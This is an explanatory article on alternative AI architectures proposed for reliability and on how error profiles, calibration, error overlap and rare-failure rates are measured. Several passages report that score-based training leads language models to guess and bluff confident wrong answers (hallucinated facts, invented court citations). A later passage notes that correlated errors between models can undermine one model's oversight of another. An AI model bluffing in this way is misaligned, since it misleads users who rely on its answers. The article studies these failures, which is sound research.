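# Alternative AI architectures proposed for reliability, and how their errors differ from those of current language models

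## Why reliability requirements lead researchers to other architectures

Most AI systems that read and write text are conventional language models. These are transformers, a type of neural network, trained to predict the next piece of a text. They can write software and solve hard mathematical problems, but they make mistakes too often for some uses. Several research groups and companies therefore propose systems with a different architecture, meaning a different arrangement of components or a different way of producing an answer. Some proposals replace one part of the network, while others keep the network unchanged and add a program that checks its output. Their backers expect these systems to make fewer errors of a particular type, or errors that are easier to catch.

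Whether a new architecture can meet reliability requirements depends on where the errors come from. Some may arise inside the network, some from the order in which it generates text, and some from its training data or the way developers score it. Changing the architecture addresses only some of these causes.

### How a conventional language model works

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. The network first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention lets a position in the text draw directly on the positions before it by computing a weight for every earlier token and mixing their vectors in proportion to those weights. The layer then transforms each vector separately. After the last layer, the network converts the final vector into a probability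 for every token in its vocabulary.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers run the network over an enormous body of text and adjust its parameters to raise the probability it assigns to each token that came next. They minimise −Σ log P(xₜ | x₍before t₎), summed over all positions t. *From Architecture to Output* (Sadi, Tasin and Naeem, 2026) points out that every term in this sum rewards agreement with the text, whether or not the text is true. In post-training, the second stage, developers use human ratings, automatic scoring and worked examples to turn the network into an assistant.

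In autoregressive generation, the system picks one token from the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. Each token the model writes becomes part of its later input, and the procedure never deletes it. The model can still write "that was wrong" and continue from the correction, as models that produce long working before their answer often do.

Hallucination, the best-known error of current language models, is output that is presented as fact but is false or unsupported by the source the model was given. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three tries it gave three different dates, all wrong. They distinguish extrinsic hallucinations like this one, which conflict with the training data or the outside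 world, from intrinsic ones, which contradict the prompt. For example, when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, which has one, the same model answered "2" or "3" in ten trials.

### What some uses demand

A reliability requirement is the highest failure rate that a use can tolerate, per task, per step or per hour. Engineers in older safety-critical fields write these requirements down. For example, IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems such as the shut-off controls in a chemical plant, has four safety integrity levels. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) lists the average probability, at each level, that a safety function may fail when it is needed. Level 1 allows between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, and each further level is ten times stricter, so level 4 allows between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000.

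Aviation is stricter still. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *14 C.F.R. § 25.4* (2024) defines an "extremely improbable" failure as one not expected to occur in the total operational life of all airplanes of a type. Catastrophic failures must be extremely improbable, which engineers conventionally read as about one in a billion per flight hour. A low probability alone is not enough. Under *AC 25.1309-1B*, the FAA's guidance on showing compliance, designers should assume that any single element will fail, however unlikely, and make sure that the result is not catastrophic. They should also count a set of failures as one failure unless the failures can be shown to be independent.

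Adding a second copy of a system gives little protection against errors that both copies make. In a worked example from the 61508 Association, a pipe has two shut-off valves, either of which can stop the flow alone, and 10% of failures have a cause common to both. By the standard's formula, these shared causes account for about nine tenths of the probability that both valves fail together.

The best language models of late 2026 meet only the loosest of these levels. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a hallucination rate of 4.2% on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual questions. This was the lowest rate among models that answered at least 45% of questions correctly. The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly, where it could instead have admitted not knowing (arrowtsx.dev, *Bigger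 models are not the way*, 2026). Since Gemini 4 Carbon answered at least 45% of questions correctly, it gave wrong answers to at most 2.3% of all questions. That figure falls numerically within level 1 but misses level 4 by a factor of several hundred. Only the magnitudes can be compared, since the units differ and the standard's calculations concern random hardware faults.

Models also fall short on easy questions when they have to be right every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 elementary prompts, such as counting the mugs in a picture, grouped into families of four variants. The top five models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. When they had to answer all four variants in a family correctly, their scores fell to between 80.5% and 92.4%, with an average of 85.8%. Four unrelated tries at 97% each would all succeed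 88.5% of the time, so a drop of this size is expected. Prompts with images accounted for 73% of wrong answers. The test overstates everyday error somewhat, because it includes only seed questions that at least one of five mid-2026 models had answered incorrectly.

The available figures on repeated success are older for agents, meaning models that carry out a task through a series of tool calls. Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, analysed 22 models that each attempted 108 office and software tasks three times. Of the model-task pairs, 12.5% had three successes, 65% had three failures, and 22.5% had mixed results. These were 2025 models, the best of which completed 38.6% of the tasks, and current models do better. The more durable finding is that 64% of the pairs with at least one success also had a failure, so models often could do a task but not dependably.

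Many uses tolerate this unreliability. A person who asks for a draft or a list of ideas reads the result anyway. When a right answer is easy to check, as in software with a good test suite, retrying is enough. In Kelly and colleagues' exam, the top five models succeeded at least once in four tries on every family. Unreliability becomes a problem when errors have serious consequences and nobody checks for them. Voss cites a public tracker that by June 2026 had recorded 1,598 US court cases with citations invented by AI, up from about 200 a year before.

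Users need to know a system's error profile as well as its total error rate. The error profile is how errors are distributed across types and inputs, and how easily they can be detected. Suppose two systems are each wrong 2% of the time, but one errs only on obscure dates and marks those answers as doubtful, while the other can err on any input and gives no warning. The first may be suitable for uses where the second is not.

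### The arithmetic of long tasks

A small error rate per step becomes a large failure rate over a long task. If each step succeeds with probability 99.9%, independently of the others, the probability of completing 1,000 steps without an error is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. To complete 99% of such tasks without an error, the system needs an error rate of about one in 100,000 steps, which is a hundred times lower.

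Correcting errors can also make a system reliable. If the error rate stays at one in 1,000 steps but 99% of the errors are repaired, only one step in 100,000 leaves a lasting error, and the chance of finishing returns to about 99%.

| Errors per step | Chance that 1,000 steps all succeed, no checking | With 90% of errors caught and repaired | With 99% caught and repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | 37% | 90% |
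| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 99.9% | 99.99% |

A checker that catches nine in ten of a model's errors improves reliability as much as a model that makes a tenth as many errors. This holds only if the caught errors are corrected properly and the checker does not have the same weaknesses as the model, and many fields have no such checker.

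### Yann LeCun's argument that errors compound

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who led AI research at Meta for 12 years, uses this arithmetic to argue against the whole design. If each token has probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. PPC Land reported that LeCun's slide concluded, "It's not fixable (without a major redesign)." In a thread reproduced in the Japanese page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, LeCun adds that training can reduce e but cannot remove the problem, and that a solution would have to give up autoregressive generation while keeping the models' fluency. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reported that LeCun now runs a company that builds world models instead.

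The algebra is sound. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, restates it as a half-life, with the chance of a fully correct answer halving about every 70 tokens at a per-token error rate of 1% and about every 700 at 0.1%. Miranda notes that this result depends on three assumptions: the error rate is constant, errors are independent of each other, and no error can be repaired.

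Error rates are not constant, and they do not always change in the models' favour. In *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents*, Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) gave small models chains of tool calls in which each result feeds the next. Even when the researchers supplied a fully correct history, the accuracy of one 8-billion-parameter model fell from 70% on one-step tasks to 54% on eight-step tasks. Its errors became more frequent as the text grew, which is worse than the constant rate the formula assumes.

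The assumption that errors are independent also fails, and LeCun himself called it a strong assumption in an interview, as *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) notes. Lee measured the dependence in agents by marking each tool call as on or off the path that most successful runs take. One call off the path made the next one 22.7 percentage points more likely to be off it too. If errors average one per 1,000 steps and are independent, 37% of 1,000-step runs are error-free. If they come in bursts of ten, 90% are error-free, because the same number of errors falls on far fewer runs, and each run that does go wrong has many more errors. The average error per token therefore does not determine how often long outputs succeed. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) reaches a related theoretical result, that the loss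 from autoregressive generation varies with how strongly the tokens of the output depend on each other.

Most of the dispute is about whether models can correct their mistakes. By LeCun's definition, e counts only the tokens after which no correct answer is possible. A model that can notice and correct its mistakes therefore has a much smaller e than the number of mistakes would suggest, and the size of e has to be measured. The blog post *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* attributes the problem to the training data, because books and articles seldom contain a mistake followed by its correction, so models trained on them had little chance to learn to correct themselves. Reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on its own attempts at problems with checkable answers, has since supplied many such examples. Miranda also considers systems with an outside checker, such as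 a program that verifies proofs. A system that can reject a step and try again moves back and forth between correct and faulty states, so its chance of success need not decay along LeCun's curve.

Noorain and colleagues' results on repair support LeCun less strongly than they first appear to, because most of the measured loss of accuracy came from the scoring rule. By the sixth step of their chains, two small models had lost nearly 70% of their clean-history accuracy to their own earlier mistakes, and none of the 580 steps that followed a mistake recovered the correct value. But the correct values depended on constants hidden inside the tools, so a model that had noticed its mistake could not have worked out what to write. When Noorain and colleagues rescored each step by whether it followed correctly from the value the model actually held, an earlier mistake cut accuracy by 15% in one model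 and 32% in the other. A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, made no errors in 298 steps, which shows only that its error rate is probably below 1%.

The argument thus describes a long answer written with no internal correction and no external check. It also applies beyond autoregressive models, because the probabilities multiply in the same way for any system that takes 1,000 dependent steps, whether it writes them from left to right or all at once. A different architecture makes long answers more reliable only if it lowers the error rate per step or makes errors more likely to be repaired.

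### Small errors inside the network

In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) try to derive the true shape of the curve from the way attention works. They study tasks with one right answer and many similar tokens, where each step needs only a few tokens of the context. Adding two long numbers, for example, takes only a digit from each and a carry at every step. They assume that the real model behaves like an ideal transformer, which always performs the task correctly, but with slightly wrong parameters. At every step, attention then gives a little weight to tokens that it should ignore. These small deviations add up over the context into an error vector, the difference between the real and the ideal network's final vectors. If the size of the error vector exceeds a threshold, the right token is no longer the nearest one, and the model writes a wrong token.

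With the further assumptions that the deviations are normally distributed and that their typical size grows in proportion to the length c of the task, the accuracy a becomes

a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2),

where Γ is the gamma function and γ its incomplete form. Only two numbers vary with the model and the prompt: r, a rate of noise per token, and q, roughly the number of wrong tokens that compete with the right one. For q = 2 the formula reduces to a = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)), which shows its character. With r at 0.0001, accuracy is above 99.9% at length 30, 98% at length 50, 63% at length 100 and 22% at length 200. An exponential curve through the same point at length 100 would give 87%, 80%, 63% and 40%. The new curve stays flat, then drops steeply.

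Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks: reversing a list, nested linear transformations, a dynamic programming problem, the tower of Hanoi puzzle, binary addition, multiplication, and decimal addition with and without a prescribed method. They ran about 200,000 prompts on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. Their formula fitted well almost everywhere, while the simple (1 − r)ⁿ did not. Their formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on decimal addition without a prescribed method, perhaps because that model switches methods with the length of the numbers. It fitted again when the prompt prescribed a single method. The tests used 2025 models on problems that a model can solve more reliably by writing a short program. Nobody has shown that the same two numbers govern errors in law or medicine.

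Two of Raju and Netrapalli's findings bear on other architectures. The first is that noise in attention appears to be a real source of error, which a different component, or even a different prompt, might reduce. When they had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite numbers as polynomials, which label each digit with its place, it multiplied more accurately than the stronger Pro model did with a plain prompt. The second finding favours the conventional design. Each time the model picks a token, it rounds its internal state to one of a fixed set of options, so the next step starts from an exact "7" even if the vector behind it was slightly off, provided the deviation was below the threshold. They regard this as a form of error correction, and its loss as a disadvantage to weigh against the benefits of systems that reason in continuous vectors without writing tokens.

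### Where the first error comes from

If an early mistake leads to later ones, a system that could go back and fix it should do much better. Sadi and colleagues tested this by asking three models (GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3.6-27B and ALLaM-2-7B) 200 questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions on mostly obscure subjects. In 111 of the answers, the model stated a wrong fact and then built at least one further claim on it, and it did not correct itself in any of them.

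Sadi and colleagues cut each answer off at the first wrong fact, replaced that fact with the correct one and let the model continue. The share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%, which fits the idea that a model makes further errors to stay consistent with its earlier ones. But substituting a different wrong fact worked as well. Later errors appeared in 39% of those answers, against 45% with the correct fact on the same items, a difference well within chance (p = 0.38). When the models were asked each question afresh, without the earlier answer, they got 2 of 111 right.

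On these questions, then, the models had no hidden knowledge that revision could bring out. It is unclear why any substitution helps. It may stop the model from elaborating on the original error, or some of the later claims may be separate inventions that happen to appear less often after a new beginning. One small model, ALLaM-2-7B, produced 72 of the 111 answers in the sample, and the models could seldom answer the questions. Revision may help more with facts that a model does know, but an architecture that can rewrite its text still cannot supply facts the model lacks.

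Kalai and colleagues explain why it is missing, and why models answer regardless. Their argument has one part for each stage of training. The first compares writing with judging. Imagine a test in which a model must sort statements into valid and invalid, half of them true statements from the training text and half random errors. Any language model can take this test: count a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that the rate at which the model generates errors is at least

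2 × (its error rate on the sorting test) − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of possible errors, which is small for birthdays because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The term δ measures how much the model's probabilities differ from those of the training text at that threshold, and pretraining tends to make it small. With both terms small, the bound depends mainly on the error rate in the sorting test. A birthday follows no pattern, so a model that never saw it can only guess in that test, and the bound then implies that it will also make errors when generating text.

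For facts without a pattern, the bound depends on the share that appear exactly once in the training text, which estimates how much the text leaves out altogether. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays. Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved an earlier version in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. They note that it gives no statistical reason for errors on facts that appear many times or on systematic matters such as arithmetic.

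The second part concerns post-training. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none, so developers who tune models to score well end up training them to guess. If a wrong answer instead lost 9 points, answering would raise the expected score only when the model was more than 90% likely to be right. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks rescored to reward abstention, which means declining to answer when confidence is too low.

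Kalai and colleagues state that their analysis does not rely on next-word prediction or on transformers, though a particular architecture can add errors of its own. Another kind of network that learns to match the same text, and that developers tune on the same tests, inherits the same problem. According to arrowtsx.dev, two large open-weight transformers of mid-2026, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, had hallucination rates of 28% and 94% on AA-Omniscience. Such a wide gap within one broad family of designs suggests that training accounts for much of how often a model bluffs. It does not show how much of the bluffing comes from missing knowledge and how much from incentives. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) observes that Kalai and colleagues name both causes without separating them by experiment.

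The theorem does not rule out models that make no errors. The crudest example, which Kalai and colleagues mention, is a model that always says "I don't know." The bound holds for systems that reproduce the distribution of their training text. A system that may decline to answer, or whose output must pass a test before anyone sees it, no longer reproduces that distribution, so the bound does not apply to it.

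### What the proposals alter

The proposals differ in which part of this process they change. State-space models replace the component that mixes context. They keep a fixed-size memory of earlier text instead of attending to every earlier token, and hybrid models combine the two methods. This change could affect the noise that Raju and Netrapalli describe and how a model handles the text in its context. It would not obviously affect errors about facts missing from the training text.

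Several alternative architectures target LeCun's third premise, that an error is permanent once made. Diffusion language models change the order in which text is generated. They start from masked text and fill in many positions over several rounds, and some versions can change tokens they have already placed. Energy-based models score whole candidate answers and search for one with a good score, while related recursive networks repeatedly revise a complete draft. Systems built on world models partly belong in this group, since many of them choose an action by predicting the results of several possible actions.

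The remaining proposals limit the effects of errors that the model will still make. Developers can restrict its outputs to a fixed list of answers or actions that includes abstaining, or they can add a checker outside the model. For example, the proof checker Lean accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from its rules.

Many of the proposed alternatives overlap with current language models. Most diffusion language models are transformers that use context from both sides of each token. Energy-based models and world models often use transformer layers too, and the program that writes proofs for Lean to check is usually a conventional language model.

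## How error profiles are measured and compared

Two hypothetical systems, A and B, can illustrate how error profiles are measured. Both answer the same 1,000 four-option questions, 200 of which ask for a date, and state their confidence in each answer. Each system gets 100 questions wrong, so both are 90% accurate.

| | A's errors | B's errors | A's stated confidence | B's stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
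| 200 date questions | 60 (30%) | 92 (46%) | 90% | 54% |
| 800 other questions | 40 (5%) | 8 (1%) | 90% | 99% |

On tasks that don't involve dates, B makes a fifth as many errors as A. On tasks that do, B's low confidence warns the user, while A reports 90% confidence for every answer. Accuracy doesn't capture these differences, so a comparison has to establish which types of error each system makes and on which inputs, whether a person or a program can detect them, whether they recur when the system runs again, and what their consequences are. If one system is to check the other, the comparison also has to establish whether they make errors on the same inputs.

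### Errors by type, input and cost

The error rate for a type of error k is

eₖ = nₖ / Nₖ,

where nₖ is the number of errors of that type and Nₖ the number of occasions on which it could have happened. The denominator matters. B's 92 date errors are 9.2% of all questions but 46% of date questions.

A test rarely has the same mix of questions as real use. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes weighting test results by how often each class of input should occur in operation. The overall error rate is then the sum of wⱼeⱼ, where wⱼ is the expected share of class j and eⱼ is the error rate on that class. If dates make up 5% of real questions instead of the 20% in the test, A's error rate is 6.25% and B's is 3.25%, even though the two systems tied on the test.

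Errors also differ in kind, and a developer who sees only the total might try to fix the wrong kind. In their study of tool calls, Noorain and colleagues distinguished choosing the wrong tool from giving a tool the wrong arguments. They also distinguished malformed calls, which the software rejects, from well-formed but wrong ones, which run without warning. All 389 errors that their models made after a correct history were wrong choices of tool.

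Models share some types of error but not others, and the overlap can depend on the task, so a comparison made in one domain may not hold in another. In *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models*, Kim, Berg-Kirkpatrick and D'Antoni (2026) found that the invalid outputs of five small open models fell into a few recurring patterns, such as calling a function that does not exist. They had another model write filters, short programs that recognise these patterns. On code in MLIR, a language used inside compilers, filters based on one model's errors caught on average 69.4% of that model's invalid outputs, but only 24.4% of other models'. On summaries that were supposed to omit private data, the figures were much closer, at 83.4% and 68.1%.

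*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) uses the classical measure of risk, which is the probability of a failure multiplied by its expected severity. Suppose systems A and B each make 100 errors in 1,000 questions. If each of A's errors costs $100, its risk is $10 per question. If 99 of B's errors cost nothing and one costs $10,000, its risk is also $10 per question, though a small firm might survive a series of $100 losses and not a single loss of $10,000. The paper notes that agents often fail as B does, with mostly harmless failures and a few catastrophic ones. Average risk doesn't show this pattern, so the worst failures need to be counted separately.

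### Confidence and repeatability

A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. To measure this, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, sort answers into bins by confidence and compute the calibration error,

Σ (n_b/N) · |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|,

where n_b is the number of answers in the bin. (They report one minus this sum, so that higher is better.) A puts everything in one bin, at 90%, and is right 90% of the time, so its calibration error is zero. B's is zero too, since it is right on 54% of dates and 99% of the rest.

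A has two faults that don't show up in its perfect score. First, its confidence is too high on dates, where it is right 70% of the time, and too low elsewhere, and the two cancel out. Second, its confidence can't be used to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The AUROC measures this ability, called discrimination, as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. A's AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance, and B's is 0.9. The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination by averaging the squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and A's Brier score is 0.09 while B's is 0.058.

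The two systems differ in practice when the user sets a confidence threshold. If both must abstain below 95% confidence, B gives 800 answers with 8 errors, an error rate of 1%, but it also withholds 108 correct answers. A gives no answers, and if the threshold were low enough for A to answer, its answers would include all 100 of its errors.

AI systems have improved more on calibration than on discrimination. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, as agents on GAIA, which involves web browsing and handling files, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service. They asked each agent to rate its own confidence after finishing a task. Calibration was noticeably better in recent models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

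For repeatability, they run each task several times and compute

C = (1/T) Σ (2pₜ − 1)²,

where T is the number of tasks and pₜ the share of runs in which task t succeeds. The score is 1 if every task always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if every task succeeds half the time. Suppose A misses the same 100 questions on every run. Its consistency is 1. A system with a 10% chance of missing any question on any run has the same accuracy, but over many runs its consistency is 0.64.

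Higher consistency is not always better. The inconsistent system gets all five runs right on only 59% of questions, against 90% for A, which is bad for anyone who relies on a single run. But if its runs are independent, taking the majority answer of five cuts its error rate from 10% to below 1%, while A would give the same wrong answers each time. Consistency should be considered alongside accuracy, since a system that is always wrong also scores 1. In Rabanser and colleagues' tests, consistency was low for all models, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones.

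### Overlap between two systems' errors

Suppose A and B each miss 100 of the 1,000 questions, and 60 of those misses are shared. Each then misses 40 that the other gets right, and both are right on 860. If their errors were independent, they would share about 10 misses (1,000 × 0.1 × 0.1), and rarely more than 16. Their joint failure rate is 6%, six times the 1% given by multiplying their error rates. Pan and colleagues warn against multiplying error rates when independence hasn't been shown.

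The McNemar test uses only the questions on which one system is right and the other wrong. With b the number that only the first system missed, and c the number that only the second missed, the statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c).

A test statistic above 3.84 would arise by chance less than 5% of the time if the systems were equally accurate. For A and B it is (40 − 40)²/80 = 0. Suppose a third system misses 70 questions, 50 of which A also misses. Only A misses 50 and only the third system misses 20, so the statistic is 12.9, which would arise by chance about once in 3,000 tests. A test that ignored the pairing would give a probability of about 1 in 60. Giving both systems the same questions therefore makes a small difference in accuracy much easier to establish. However, the test does not measure overlap, and the result for A and B would be zero whether they shared 60 misses, 10 or none.

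Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced error consistency to measure the overlap itself. It applies Cohen's kappa, an older statistic for agreement between two raters, to whether each answer is right or wrong. The observed agreement is the share of questions on which both systems are right or both are wrong, here 0.92. For accuracies a₁ and a₂, the agreement expected from independent systems is

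c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) = 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82,

and error consistency is the excess as a share of the largest possible excess:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp) = 0.10 / 0.18 ≈ 0.56.

A κ of 1 means that the systems are right and wrong on exactly the same questions, 0 means no more overlap than chance, and a negative value means less overlap than chance. Correcting for chance matters because two unrelated systems this accurate would agree on 82% of questions, so 92% agreement shows less similarity than it seems to.

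In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) interpret κ, for two equally accurate systems, as the share of questions on which one copies the other's result while answering the rest independently. Copying on 56% of questions gives about 56 shared misses, and the other 44% add about 4 by chance, for a total of 60. They also found that sampling noise could explain many published differences in κ between image models. Even with 1,000 questions, the 95% confidence interval for a κ of 0.56 runs from about 0.47 to 0.64.

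κ has two weaknesses that matter particularly for reliability. It cannot reach 1 when two systems differ in accuracy. If a system misses only 20 questions, its κ with A is just 0.31 even if A misses all 20 too. κ is also unstable near perfect accuracy. If two systems each miss one of 1,000 questions, κ is 1 when they miss the same question and about 0 when they miss different ones. For very reliable systems, it is better to report the joint failures directly.

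A high κ also doesn't prove that two systems work alike, because some questions are harder than others. A and B are both weak on dates. If their errors were independent within each topic, they would share 92 × 60/200 misses on dates and 8 × 40/800 on the rest, or about 28 in all. The topic alone therefore accounts for 18 of the 50 excess shared misses, and sorting the questions more finely by difficulty might explain more. Mistakes in the answer key also add shared misses, because two systems that both give the correct answer are both marked wrong. Such mistakes can be common. Rabanser and colleagues kept only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24.

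Error consistency also doesn't account for which wrong answers the models chose. Suppose A and B chose the same wrong option on 45 of their 60 shared misses. Their agreement when both are wrong is 45/60, or 75%, compared with 33% if they chose randomly among three wrong options. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used this measure to compare hundreds of models. A user who cross-checks by accepting an answer only when A and B agree accepts 905 answers, including these 45 wrong ones (5%). This catches 55 of B's 100 errors. Filtering by B's own confidence caught 92 but withheld more answers.

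CAPA, short for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement, puts these pieces together. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, kept the form of κ but changed both terms. Observed agreement becomes the probability that the two systems would pick the same option if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities:

c_obs = average over questions of Σ p₁(o) · p₂(o), summed over the options o.

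For expected agreement, let p̄₁ and p̄₂ be the average probability that each system gives the right option, and m the number of options. Then

c_exp = p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) / (m − 1),

with 1/(m − 1) averaged over questions if m varies. Where the probabilities are unavailable, the chosen option counts as 1 and the others as 0. For A and B that gives (0.905 − 0.813)/(1 − 0.813), or about 0.49. It would be 0.57 if all 60 shared misses matched and 0.25 if none did, while κ stays at 0.56 throughout. When answers are free text, Goel and colleagues drop the second term of c_exp, because two independent systems would almost never write the same wrong answer.

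Because CAPA uses probabilities, it rates two models that split 49 to 51 and 51 to 49 between two options as nearly the same, even though their top answers differ. However, CAPA can be 0 even when a model is compared with an exact copy of itself. If the model gives the correct one of two options a probability of 0.7 on every question, observed and expected agreement are both 0.58. A low value does not necessarily mean that the models differ, because CAPA measures how often their sampled answers would match beyond chance.

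### What makes a comparison fair

To attribute a difference in errors to the architecture, an experimenter has to change the architecture and keep everything else as equal as possible. Training data is the first thing to match, because a model cannot recall facts that were not in it. The tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, affects spelling, counting and arithmetic. Model size affects nearly everything, and post-training strongly affects whether a model guesses or abstains. The pairs of Pythia and Mamba models that Sadi and colleagues compared share their training text and tokenizer and are close in size, but their training settings and some other parts of the network differ. With only one trained model of each kind, an experimenter also cannot tell whether a second training run would give the same result.

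Comparisons should also match the amount of computation each system uses to answer. If a new system revises its answer over ten rounds, the conventional model should get ten attempts and a vote, or a comparable amount of computation to work through the problem before it answers. If systems can decline to answer, their error rates are comparable only when they answer the same share of questions.

Tools can affect error rates more than all of these factors. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) tested four language models on turning plain descriptions into SysML v2, a formal language for describing engineered systems. On the first attempt, 309 of the 604 combinations of prompt and model (51%) passed a conformance checker. All 604 eventually passed when the checker guided further attempts, even though the models were the same. If a study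 had compared a new architecture using the checker with a conventional model working without it, the improvement would have been wrongly attributed to the architecture.

The last baseline is ordinary software. A short search program solves any standard Sudoku, so a high score may show that a network has learned to search, but it is not a reason to use the network for solving Sudoku.

Companies' own benchmarks seldom meet these conditions. They typically compare a system trained for one task with general-purpose models that were not, as when Logical Intelligence tested its energy-based model Kona against large language models on Sudoku. The specialised system may differ from the others in data, size, tuning and permitted tools all at once. The result can still help a buyer choose a product for that task if the other models were run the way the buyer would run them. Testing whether the architecture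 mattered would require training a conventional transformer on the same task data and comparing the two.

### How many trials a rare failure needs

Small error rates are hard to measure. B missed 8 of 800 questions, or 1%, but its true error rate could plausibly be between 0.4% and 2%. When testing for the rates in safety standards, evaluators hope to see no failures at all, and they must decide how many failure-free trials are enough.

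If a system fails with probability p on each trial, independently, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. When this chance is below 5%, a run of n trials without a failure supports the claim, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below p. The number of trials needed is ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), or about 3/p.

| Failure rate to rule out | Error-free trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
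| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 |
| 1 in a billion | about 3 billion |

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this arithmetic to tests for harmful outputs. Finding no harmful outputs on 520 prompts, the size of one public test set, supports only a harmful-output rate below 0.57%. The 604 successes in SysML v2 likewise support a failure rate below about 0.5%. This rate covers only failures to satisfy the checker, which can pass a description of the wrong machine.

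In practice, 3/p trials is a minimum, where p is the permitted failure rate. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7/p. Even a system whose true failure rate is p/2 has only a 22% chance of completing 3/p trials without a failure. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* gives a formula for estimating the failure rate itself, which does not require a run without failures. For a true rate of p/2 and a margin of error of the same size, the formula gives about 7.7/p trials, or 77,000 when the permitted rate is 1 in 10,000.

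The trials must also be independent and resemble real use, and somebody has to notice the failures. Ten rewordings of one question are not ten independent trials. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to medical evidence that uses the same 3/n rule, advises readers to ask how thoroughly a study looked for harm before they trust a report of none. Pan and colleagues point out that evidence about one configuration may no longer hold after a change to the model, the prompt or a tool, so a provider that updates its model every few months may have to start the count again each time. Running 300,000 trials may be practical when a program can mark the answers, but not when a doctor or a lawyer has to judge each one.

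Testing alone cannot practically show that software meets aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Three billion hours of testing would take about 340,000 years with a single unit, or 340 years with a thousand running in parallel. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli at NASA, reached this conclusion about conventional programs decades before language models. The paper also rejected the shortcut of running several separately written versions and multiplying their failure rates, because it assumes that the versions fail independently.

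## State-space and hybrid models: what changes when attention is replaced

A state-space model replaces attention and usually keeps the rest of a conventional language model's design, so it still learns to predict the next token and generates text from left to right. Researchers can therefore train one on the same text as a transformer and compare the two models' errors, which is harder with most other proposed architectures.

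### How the memory works

Researchers call a state-space model's fixed-size memory its state, and the model updates it at each token. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, write the update as

hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ,

where xₜ is the vector for the current token and hₜ the state after reading it. The matrix Aₜ determines how much of the old state survives, and Bₜ what the new token adds. The layer's output is Cₜhₜ, a reading of the state, plus in some versions a term that passes the current token straight through.

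Suppose the state is a single number and A is always 0.9. Each token's contribution shrinks by a tenth at every later step, so after 50 steps only 0.5% is left. With A at 0.999, 95% is left, but the state retains irrelevant words just as well. S4, an early design, uses the same matrices for all tokens, so it treats a filler word and a name alike.

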